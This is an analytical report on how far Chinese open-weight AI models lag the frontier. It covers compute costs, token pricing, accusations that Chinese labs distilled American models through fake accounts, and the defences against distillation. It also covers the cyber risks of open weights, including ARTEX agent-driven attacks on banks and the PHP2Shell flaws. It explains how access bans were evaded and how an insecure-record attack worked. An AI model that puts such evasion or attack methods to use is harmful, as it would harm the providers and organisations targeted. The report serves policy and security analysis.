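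The GPT-5 figure is much less certain. OpenAI hasn't published the model's size or the amount of training text, and Epoch AI calls its estimate speculative. The ratio would fall to about four if the estimate is three times too high, and rise to 34 if it is three times too low. OpenAI probably used considerably more compute, but nobody outside the company can say whether it was five times as much or twenty.

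The table also shows that compute is a fairly poor predictor of scores. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, appears to have used more than 80 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 but scored slightly lower. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used about as much as the Chinese models. A leading company may also use compute to improve abilities that a general index barely measures, such as reliability over long tasks or the skills that show up in private tests.

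### Why it is cheaper to follow

A follower can use what earlier developers published. DeepSeek-V4 was trained with Muon, an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training) that other researchers had introduced and Moonshot AI had already used in modified form for Kimi K2. Moonshot AI released its sandbox software under a permissive licence along with K3's weights, so the next company needn't write its own. Developers have also published a way to split a very large model across thousands of chips. 腾讯科技 points out that Nvidia ran training steps for a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 chips in 2021.

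Followers also know what to aim for. Suppose a leading company tries ten ideas at $5 million each, finds one that works, and spends $50 million on the final run, for a total of $100 million. A competitor who learns which idea worked can reproduce it for $5 million and spend $50 million on its own final run, for a total of $55 million. The follower saves almost half without being better at engineering. Cloutier and colleagues see this pattern in every era of language models. Distillation can reduce the cost further.

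Meanwhile, algorithms are improving. DeepSeek's small V4 Flash uses 13 billion parameters per token and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, which comes to 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter less than the original V3. Yet in DeepSeek's internal tests, the base version of V4 Flash beat the base version of V3.2, a later and further-trained version of V3, on most benchmarks.

Hardware also gets cheaper, but Chinese companies benefit less because American export controls limit which chips they can buy. 腾讯科技 guesses that Moonshot AI has thousands of chips equivalent to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but no large installation of the newer GB200 systems.

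#### What a delay of some months saves

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of using AI to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell fastest just after a model first reached a score, at 66 percent a quarter (75-fold a year), and the decline slowed to 32 percent a quarter two years later.

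If a cost falls by a factor r each year, then after m months it is 1/r^(m/12) of what it was. For a user who waits, this means:

| Delay | Cost left at the average rate (13-fold) | Cost left at the early rate (75-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 53% | 34% |
| 4 months | 43% | 24% |
| 6 months | 28% | 12% |
| 8 months | 18% | 6% |

The early rate probably doesn't last eight months, so the last entry in the right-hand column is optimistic. A user who can wait four months for a given level of ability should expect to pay less than half as much for it.

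These figures are for the cost of using models, and training costs don't necessarily fall with it. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down. When the price falls because a profit margin disappears, training doesn't become cheaper for developers trying to catch up.

Moonshot AI's own claims suggest that training costs fall far more slowly. The company says K3 turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, which came out a year earlier. If everyone improved at that rate, the training compute needed for a given ability would fall by 37 percent in six months and take more than two and a half years to fall elevenfold. Kimi K2.5 followed GPT-5 by less than six months, so general progress in algorithms can't explain most of the difference in Epoch AI's estimates.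 Other possible explanations include a mistaken estimate for GPT-5, the advantages of following, and spending by OpenAI that didn't raise GPT-5's index score.

The falling cost of use doesn't favour open models in particular. In Roodman and Bye's most striking example, OpenAI's closed model o3 scored 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, for 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna, also a closed OpenAI model, reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question. The economist Tabarrok (2026) concludes in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models threaten the leading companies less than they appear to, since those companies also keep making each level of performance cheaper. This agrees with Thompson's argument that followers chase a falling price. Tabarrok's conclusion holds only if the leaders pass the savings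 on, which they have less reason to do where nobody competes with them.

### Why the price per token misleads

Kimi K3's weights are free to download, but the 1.56-terabyte file would fill 20 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, leaving almost no room for users' text. At $2 an hour per chip, running them costs $40 an hour, or $350,000 a year, whether they serve one person or thousands. Most people buy tokens from a hosting service because it can spread that cost across many customers. According to 许, K3's licence also requires a host to sign a separate commercial agreement with Moonshot AI if the host and its affiliates together earn more than $20 million a year.

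People usually compare the cost of models by the price of a million tokens. The investor Tunguz made this comparison in July 2026, assuming 90 percent input tokens and 10 percent output tokens. By his calculation, the median leading open-weight model was about 15 percent cheaper than GPT-5.2, and DeepSeek V4 Flash was about 90 percent cheaper.

The result depends on what kind of tokens a customer buys. An agent sends the same instructions and files to the model again and again, and companies charge much less for input that they have recently processed and kept in a cache. CAISI lists these prices for a million tokens:

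| | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.74 | $0.0145 | $3.48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 | $0.075 | $4.50 |

With Tunguz's mixture and no caching, a million tokens cost $1.91 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $1.13 from OpenAI, so V4 Pro is 70 percent more expensive. If all the input comes from the cache, the cost falls to 36 cents from DeepSeek and 52 cents from OpenAI, which makes V4 Pro 30 percent cheaper.

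Models also need different numbers of tokens for the same task, and some fail more often. A better measure is

cost per solved task = cost per attempt / chance of success

A model that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $2 per solved task. One that costs $1.60 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time costs $1.78 per solved task. The customer also has to find the failures, and finding them may cost more than the tokens.

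#### CAISI's comparison

CAISI used the token prices above to measure what V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini cost to run on tasks, which is stronger evidence than token prices alone. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. Its cost ranged from 53 percent less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 percent more, so neither model is cheaper for every kind of work.

CAISI's cost comparison leaves out failed attempts because it counts only tasks that both models solved. It also excludes both held-out benchmarks, because CAISI's method couldn't yet handle PortBench's partial credit and GPT-5.4 mini had no score on ARC-AGI-2. CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own cloud servers but used DeepSeek's prices, so a hospital running the model on site would have a different bill.

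This comparison is less useful to a customer who needs the abilities of GPT-5.5, because V4 Pro's low price doesn't matter for a task it can't solve. V4 Pro solved fewer than half as many of the hacking exercises as GPT-5.5.

#### Whether users really pay less

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows that estimates of how fast AI prices are falling depend heavily on the method. Zhu, at the University of Oxford, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Prices fell about 10 percent a year when he followed the same models from month to month, as statistical agencies do for software, and by about half when he adjusted for the rising quality of the models on sale. But the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell.

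Roodman and Bye's 13-fold fall is compatible with this. They look for the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, which is often a small new one. Zhu looks at prices across the market, where many buyers have moved to models that reason for longer. Someone with a routine task that an old model could already do may pay far less every year, while a company that always buys the newest agent may save nothing. The exact rates also depend on the choice of benchmarks. When Zhu left out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the annual rate of price change moved by 0.49 on a logarithmic scale, two thirds of the quality-adjusted fall of 0.73.

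### Whether following can stay cheap

Following is cheap relative to leading, but if the leaders' training runs keep growing, a follower that needs a fixed fraction of their compute has to increase its own just as fast. If compute triples every year and its hourly price stays the same, a $10 million run becomes a $270 million run in three years. Nathan Lambert's essay title *Open models in perpetual catch-up* fits this situation well, since the follower can keep going indefinitely but has to spend more and more to do so.

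Chinese developers' training runs have already grown. By the estimates above, DeepSeek's pre-training compute tripled in the 16 months between V3 and V4 Pro, slightly more than doubling each year. Kimi K3 uses more than three times as many parameters per token as K2 did. Anthropic's total spending on compute has grown fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI. Those totals include the cost of serving customers, so the companies' training runs may have grown more slowly.

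The shortage of chips is a more serious obstacle for China's larger companies than the money, which wouldn't stop them on its own. According to the November 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has only 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The figures are based on where the chips are, so China's share excludes machines that Chinese companies rent abroad.

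China's computing capacity may be just enough at present. The United States has about seven times as much, and if the estimate for GPT-5 is roughly right, a Chinese follower needs about an eleventh of the leader's training compute. But several Chinese companies share the chips, and all of them also need chips for experiments and customers. *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI suspended new subscriptions in July 2026 because demand for K3 strained its computing capacity. A company in that position has to choose between serving its users and training its next model. Publishing the weights relieves some of the pressure, since other companies can then serve the model on their own chips.

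New AI computing capacity worldwide is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If China keeps its share and its companies' training runs grow at that rate, they can keep pace with leaders whose runs also grow 2.5-fold. If the leaders' runs grow fourfold a year instead, the ratio of their size to that of Chinese runs will grow 1.6-fold each year, from eleven today to about 45 after three years. Chinese companies would then need much better algorithms or more help from distillation to keep their lag from growing.

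Buying more computing capacity is slow and expensive. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and another $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A follower can avoid building on that scale as long as the leaders' advances are easy to reproduce in small experiments. It would lose much of this advantage if future advances came mainly from reinforcement learning on a scale that only the largest data centres can support.

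Release dates up to December 2026 don't show that the shortage of chips has clearly slowed Chinese open models so far. Kimi K3.1 Pro had a shorter lag on release than K3 because Moonshot AI put far more computing power into post-training. The widening gap in computing power is still a reason to expect Chinese open models to fall further behind.

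## How much of the catching up comes from copying American models

A company that is short of chips can skip some of its own research by learning from a rival's finished model. American companies and government agencies accuse Chinese developers of doing this on a huge scale, by distilling Claude, GPT and other closed models. The accusers have published fairly detailed evidence that Chinese companies gathered those models' answers, but no estimate of how many months this saved the companies.

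### What answers and reasoning can teach

A company that distils its own model can record the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. It then adjusts the student to reduce

L = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

where p(x) is the teacher's probability for token x, q(x) is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The student learns which word was best, which others would have done nearly as well and which were wrong. An outsider who buys answers usually sees only the words the teacher chose, so it needs many more examples to learn the same thing.

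A model's final answer to a hard problem also leaves out most of its reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines "protected reasoning" as the model's internal record of its work on a task, which can contain information missing from the final answer. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment on programming and defensive security. Student models trained on the exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries of it, even after some further reinforcement learning.

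A developer can also use a closed model without imitating it, by having it grade the attempts of the developer's own model and using the grades as the score in reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek used Claude in this way. Other campaigns aim to produce tens of thousands of new tasks for a model to practise on.

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 gives an idea of how much a small model can gain from training on a stronger model's output. A 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba scored 47 percent on a mathematics contest after reinforcement learning alone. The same model scored 73 percent when trained instead on about 800,000 examples from R1, which itself scored 80 percent. This kind of training helps most when a small model learns from a much stronger one, however, and a model close to the frontier has less to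 gain from it.

A lab that trains its model on another model's answers doesn't get that model's weights or the software that trained it. Its own model must also have learned enough in pre-training to benefit from those answers, so the lab still has to pay for pre-training and find the chips for it.

### Permitted and forbidden distillation

Distillation involves the same calculation whether or not the teacher model's owner consents. Anthropic calls distillation legitimate and says that leading companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It objects to competitors who break its terms of service and get around its ban on commercial access from China. They usually do so through resellers, who run thousands of accounts under false names and mix distillation requests with those of ordinary customers.

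Some cases are less clear. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that companies also buy old conversations from resellers, who saved them without the users' knowledge. A company that does this may never have sent Claude a question. The main American government document on the subject also lists gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, among those Moonshot AI distilled. Anyone can collect that model's answers without an account.

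### The accusations and the replies

In its first detailed accusation, on 23 February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said that data attached to the requests led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot AI staff. It also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Such behaviour is hard to explain as ordinary use, but Anthropic did not publish the records, so outsiders can't check who was behind the accounts.

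The White House took up the accusation on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, signed a memorandum about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities based mainly in China, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In June Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026).

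On 21 July, shortly before Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese companies with sanctions and said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones, as Fedasiuk recounts. Such traces are weak evidence by themselves, because text written by Claude and GPT is all over the internet and a developer can pick it up by accident. The next day, Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5, as Chow (2026) reports in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*.

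On 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies accuse Alibaba of distilling several Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve Qwen's programming, customer service and image creation. They add that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

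Parts of the warning are careless. The agencies say that DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 on data taken from twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025. Their list includes Grok 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out between July and September 2025, long after the original R1 and V3. The agencies may mean later updates of R1 and V3, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would still have come out too late for the period they give.

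Two days later, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies and raised its count for Alibaba to 151 million exchanges between May and July. The radio station WDEZ reports a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 a day per account. The June figure covers 22 April to 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, so the two counts overlap and can't be added together. On 30 September OpenAI reported a campaign to extract its models' protected reasoning and accused Moonshot AI of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

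China's foreign ministry rejected the agencies' warning as "unfounded accusations or smears". Spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the reporters. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the campaign against distillation as a sign of American unease about China's open models. That may be true, but it doesn't address the evidence about the accounts. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that the US government had taken no punitive action against the companies by 20 November.

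### How much the copying explains

The three agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' AI development, "not merely a supplement". They say it makes development significantly faster and cheaper, but not by how much. Anthropic says only that Chinese advances depend on it "in significant part". EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

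The table roughly compares Anthropic's counts with the amount of text in pre-training, assuming 2,000 tokens per exchange and a pre-training run of 30 trillion tokens.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Tokens | Share of pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.3 billion | 0.001% |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 6.8 billion | 0.02% |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 26 billion | 0.09% |
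| Alibaba (May to July) | 151 million | 302 billion | 1% |

The real amounts could be ten times larger if most exchanges were long programming sessions. Anthropic also counted only what it detected on its own model. But some of the traffic may have had nothing to do with training. MiniMax, for example, used Anthropic's programming tool for its ordinary software work, according to the three agencies. Even at ten times the amount, answers from American models can hardly have supplied most of the general knowledge in these models. They could still have mattered a great deal in post-training, where a small amount of good data can change a model's behaviour considerably.

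Timing also limits what Kimi K3 could have learned from Claude Fable 5, which the agencies say Moonshot AI used to train K3. K3 went on sale at most six weeks after Fable 5 came out, which was probably too soon for Moonshot AI to have used Fable 5's answers in pre-training. The campaign that OpenAI detected began in the first week of July, so it is more likely to have helped Kimi K3.1 Pro than K3. Moonshot AI had much longer to learn from older American models.

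Fedasiuk accepts that distillation helps a model begin to reason, but he attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning. He also credits Moonshot AI with developing its own method for coordinating many agents. Dean Ball, who had recently joined OpenAI, judged that distillation couldn't explain away K3's performance. This is an opinion rather than a measurement, but it carries some weight because OpenAI itself complains about distillation and would benefit from the opposite conclusion.

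Kratsios's memorandum gives another reason to doubt that copying closes the whole gap. In it, he warned that distilled models can appear comparable on select benchmarks, as ASIS International reports, and said that copying doesn't reproduce an American model's full capabilities (Washington Examiner, 2026, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*). If so, distillation would shorten the lag much more on some tests than in real work. CAISI's results for V4 Pro on held-out tests fit this. But K3 came close to Fable 5 on office tasks with private input files, so its strength isn't limited to well-known benchmarks.

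The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) is more worried about the long run. It argues that Chinese developers keep the gains from each generation of American models they distil, just as AI is beginning to speed up AI research. On this view, even a small saving could grow, because a better model helps its developer build the next one. The argument depends on how much models speed up research, and on whether companies with fewer chips can use that help as well as the leaders can.

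Distillation most likely serves as a shortcut in post-training, especially for reasoning, programming and tool use. The evidence is too thin to say whether losing it would set Chinese developers back by weeks or by many months.

### What the October defences could show

On 12 October Anthropic announced new defences that restrict access to Claude's reasoning and make it harder to extract on a large scale. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that early evidence suggests the defences cut the data harvested by around 90 to 99 percent. The company said that Zhipu (Z.ai) had distilled the hacking abilities of leading American models while developing GLM-5.3.

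A campaign the size of Alibaba's would still bring in as much as 15 million full exchanges if it lost 90 percent of its data, but only 1.5 million if it lost 99 percent. The larger figure is nearly the total that Anthropic had attributed to all three companies in February.

杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* that Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts and estimated its false alarm rate at below 0.1 percent. That could still mean hundreds of mistakes in every million legitimate requests. Radar Digital (2026) points out in *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* that customers may have to pay for a blocked request even though they get no answer.

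OpenAI has strengthened its defences too. In its own tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54 percent of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O'Shei. He objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need to see it, because it often contains the first sign that an automated process is going wrong.

If copying explains much of the catching up, the lag of Chinese models should grow once these defences take effect. Kimi K3.1 Pro came too early to test this, because it went on sale 11 days after Anthropic's announcement. Chinese companies may also have stored enough answers from American models to train several more of their own. A small increase in the lag would be hard to distinguish from normal variation. On Raschka's measure, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro were between 64 and 130 days behind at release,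 so a lag of 110 days in 2027 would not be unusual.

A longer lag could also come from the chip shortage, or from a new training method that a closed-model company kept secret. Comparing the accused companies with open developers that obey the terms of service would help. If American open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron fell behind by the same amount, the defences would be an unlikely cause. If only the Chinese models fell behind, the chip shortage could still explain the lag.

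The lag might also stay the same even if distillation matters, because developers could turn to closed models with weaker defences or to open models that have already learned from Claude. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that some defences that seem to work right after distillation fail once the student model is trained further.

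A controlled experiment would give a clearer answer. A developer could post-train two copies of the same pre-trained model in the same way, except that only one would be trained on the harvested answers. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, OpenAI gained roughly a point a month on Epoch AI's index, so if the copy without the answers scored three points lower, distillation would have given that model about three months of progress. The accused companies are best placed to run it, but they would have to admit to having the data. Outside researchers could approximate the experiment with a fully open model and a teacher whose licence allows distillation.

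## Whether open release has made AI more dangerous

Anthropic says Z.ai copied some of GLM-5.3's hacking abilities from American models. Even if that is true, publishing the weights may not have made the world more dangerous. Attackers already had closed models, older open ones and many ordinary hacking tools, and defenders can use GLM-5.3 too.

### A test for added harm

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a test for marginal risk, the harm that a release adds, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An analyst works through these steps:

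1. State the threat. The analyst says who would attack whom, and how the model would help. "A criminal uses the model to steal customer records from a bank" is specific enough to check, while "hackers could misuse the model" isn't.
2. Estimate the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm people could do without the open model, using closed models, search engines and ordinary software.
3. Examine the existing defences, such as software updates, access controls and the police, and how well they work against this threat.
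4. Look for evidence of added harm by comparing what attackers achieve with the open model and what they would have achieved without it.
5. Judge how easily people can defend themselves against the addition. A danger that a software update removes in a week is less serious than one that lasts for years.

They also ask analysts to state their assumptions and uncertainties. The fourth step is the hardest, because it requires a guess about events that never took place. In symbols,

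added harm = (attacks × average damage) with the release − (attacks × average damage) without it

Suppose that criminals carry out 100 attacks with an open model in a year. Without it, they would have carried out 85 attacks, 60 with closed models and 25 by hand, so the release added only 15. But suppose the open model also let them steal more, raising the average damage per attack from $1 million to $2 million. The added harm is then $200 million − $85 million = $115 million, most of it from attacks that would have happened anyway. A count of attacks that involved open models can therefore overstate or understate the added harm.

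Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues judged in 2024 that open models added little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws, and considerably more in the creation of sexual images of people who hadn't consented. Their conclusion about software flaws is out of date because the leading open language models they discussed were of the Llama 2 generation, but their steps for assessing risk still apply.

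### The warnings about Claude Mythos

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it warned that abilities like the model's would soon spread, possibly to people who wouldn't use them safely. It said the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) quotes this warning and two stronger ones from the same week. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected the model to give attackers a huge supply of zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) and wrote that "it would be chaos".

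They had some grounds for alarm. ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* reports that Mythos found flaws up to 27 years old in basic open-source code, which millions of automated tests and many experts had missed. One guest in that discussion advises Anthropic, but there is also evidence from outside the company's circle. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, rates Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in hacking ability since the institute began testing in 2023. Anthropic's commercial interest in warning people doesn't determine whether the warning was right.

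Security practitioners raised a different objection, which concerns the second step of the test. TrustedSec's *Mythos Memory Loss and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing* argues that most organisations have more ordinary problems, such as stolen passwords, phishing, ransomware and known but unpatched flaws. A model that finds new flaws adds to these problems without replacing them.

"Hacking" covers at least two threats. One is finding unknown flaws in widely used software, which takes an exceptionally capable model and could expose millions of machines at once. The Mythos warnings were mostly about this threat. The other is automating ordinary break-ins, for which a much weaker model may be enough. The lag of the best open models is very useful for estimating when attackers will be able to find unknown flaws privately, but not for estimating the risk of ordinary break-ins, because older open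 models may already be good enough for those.

By June, some security writers thought people were worrying about the wrong model. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had just warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took this to mean that governments no longer believed they could keep such abilities from malicious people. Saxe made a similar argument about Z.ai's earlier open-weight model in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. Saxe also expects criminals to fine-tune open models to run long romance and investment scams with very little supervision, a threat that involves no software flaws.

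### How long defenders have to prepare

In July 2026 AISI estimated that open-weight models were 4–7 months behind the frontier in hacking, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 separate tasks. People with less than about three years of security experience could typically solve 43 of them, and 8 required an expert. GLM-5.2's lag was about the same at every level of difficulty.

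The figure of seven months comes from simulated company networks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months before it. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. The networks also have no staff trying to stop the attack, so all the models might do worse against a well-defended company. But the researchers didn't tune the open models for the tests, as a determined attacker might, so they probably underestimated those models slightly. A separate study found that GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, was 5.7 months behind, according to 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452*.

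Epoch AI's October estimate of a 6-to-7-month lag is for GLM-5.3. On Epoch's index of hacking ability, GLM-5.3 scored 160, compared with 157 for GPT-5.4, from March, and 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview, both from April. By October, the leading closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

When Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, the lag was about four to five months, within AISI's range of 4 to 7 months. The October figure makes open models look further behind because Epoch AI counted back from October, nearly two months after the release.

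AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the newest closed models. For an unknown software flaw, several things have to happen in that time. Someone must find the flaw and report it privately to the people who maintain the software. They have to confirm it, write a correction and make sure that the correction doesn't break anything else. Then every organisation that uses the software has to install it. The defenders win the race only if

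time to find + time to correct + time to install < lag

If these take two months, one month and three months, a lag of four and a half months leaves some users exposed for six weeks. Finding flaws faster doesn't help those users much, because installation takes three of the six months.

Attackers can use a published security fix to find the flaw it corrects. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report Epoch AI's finding that GLM-5.3 can build working attacks from fixes that haven't yet reached users.

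The PHP2Shell flaws show how little time defenders may have to repair their systems before attacks begin. These two old flaws in PHP, a programming language used on nearly 70 percent of websites, could let an attacker take over a server without a password. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) reports that researchers found them partly with an OpenAI model, which *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* (Forlini, 2026) identifies as GPT-5.6 Sol. PHP's maintainers released fixes on 21 October. The American cybersecurity agency CISA had seen no attacks that day, according to *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* (Lake, 2026). By 25 October an attacker had used the flaws to take over 25 servers. On 26 October CISA gave federal civilian agencies three days to repair their systems.

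A long lag doesn't help organisations that fail to install security updates, or that use equipment whose maker no longer provides them. It also doesn't protect against weak passwords and badly designed access controls, which attackers can exploit with the models they already have.

### GLM-5.3 as a test case

If an open model as capable as Mythos would cause a disaster, releasing one should show it. Lambert thought one had already been released. A few weeks before the worst of October's news, he wrote that GLM-5.3 had crossed the Mythos threshold "by all measures". Its weights had been public for over a month, and there was little public evidence that much had changed. He argued that if the weights of Mythos itself had leaked in April, there would have been more attacks, but the world would have been "more or less fine". He added that people who feared open weights had in effect made a testable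 prediction, and he expected it to be wrong.

A wave of security incidents and newly disclosed flaws followed, including PHP2Shell, and people began to call it "Black October". When Lambert returned to the subject on 30 October, he largely stood by his argument but was "nervous about it" and noted that he isn't a cybersecurity expert. He admitted that he should have explained what he meant by "fine", and he gave more credit to the safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability but not a catastrophe. He now expects that software companies will have to spend heavily to change how they work. He wrote that the chaos had so far affected only people who run large digital products.

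His original argument assumed that GLM-5.3 was as good as Mythos Preview "by all measures", which is too strong. On Epoch AI's index, GLM-5.3 was five points below Mythos Preview and two below GPT-5.5. Some scores depend on only a few tests, so it may still have been as good as Mythos. But because this is uncertain, the quiet month after GLM-5.3's release is weaker evidence of what effect Mythos would have had.

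A month is also too short a test. Attackers need time to adapt their tools to a new model, and victims often discover attacks late. Even within that month, by late September, someone was breaking into South Korean banks with tools that included GLM-5.3.

The warnings were also hard to prove wrong. Wiblin didn't say how many victims would amount to a disaster, and Anthropic wrote only that the fallout could be severe. A reader can therefore conclude that the warnings were exaggerated because October 2026 fell short of a "disaster", or that Lambert was wrong because it wasn't "fine". A useful prediction would have named a date and a measure, such as the number of hospitals that had to turn patients away.

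### Which incidents involved open models

People found the PHP2Shell flaws with a closed model, not an open-weight one, and OpenAI says they did so before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). Many website owners then took their sites offline. Popular AI's *PHP2Shell* (2026) points out that these shutdowns were precautions and don't show that anyone had hacked the sites, although they looked like the result of a huge attack.

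The clearest connection to open models is ARTEX, an open-source program released in July 2026. Vehent (2026) explains in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* that ARTEX divides a break-in among several AI agents, from the first survey of the target to the theft of data, and sends their work to a separate language model that the user chooses. According to gHale (2026) in *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory*, the FBI says that attackers have used ARTEX since at least August against organisations worldwide, including manufacturers, banks, governments and health care providers.

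Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) reports 2,557 systems that had hosted the program, of which 1,608 were still running and publicly reachable. Companies also hire people to test their security with this kind of tool, so not every copy belongs to a criminal.

The attacks on South Korean finance took place between late September and early October, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). Seven institutions reported breaches. The agents looked for online services that returned private data, then changed the customer or loan number in the request and repeated this in bulk. This method works when a server checks that a user has logged in but not that the requested record belongs to them. Vehent says security staff have been reporting such mistakes for twenty years.

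CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) links the campaign to computers the attacker used. The suspect may be a 26-year-old in Guangdong, China, according to AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026). If one person carried out the whole campaign, AI probably replaced a lot of labour, though nobody has said how skilled the suspect was.

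Later in October a China-linked group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda used ARTEX for espionage. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) says the group also used DeepSeek and "another commercial LLM", targeted more than 200 organisations and broke deep into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) says that neither CrowdStrike's report nor the press coverage of it cites confirmation from a government or a victim. CrowdStrike also sells protection against such attacks.

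The attack on the 25 servers is harder to classify. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports that investigators found traces of both open and closed models on the attacker's machines. The suspected China-linked attacker began with about 19,000 firewalls visible on the internet, narrowed them to 240 and took control of 25, including three in a US government-affiliated network.

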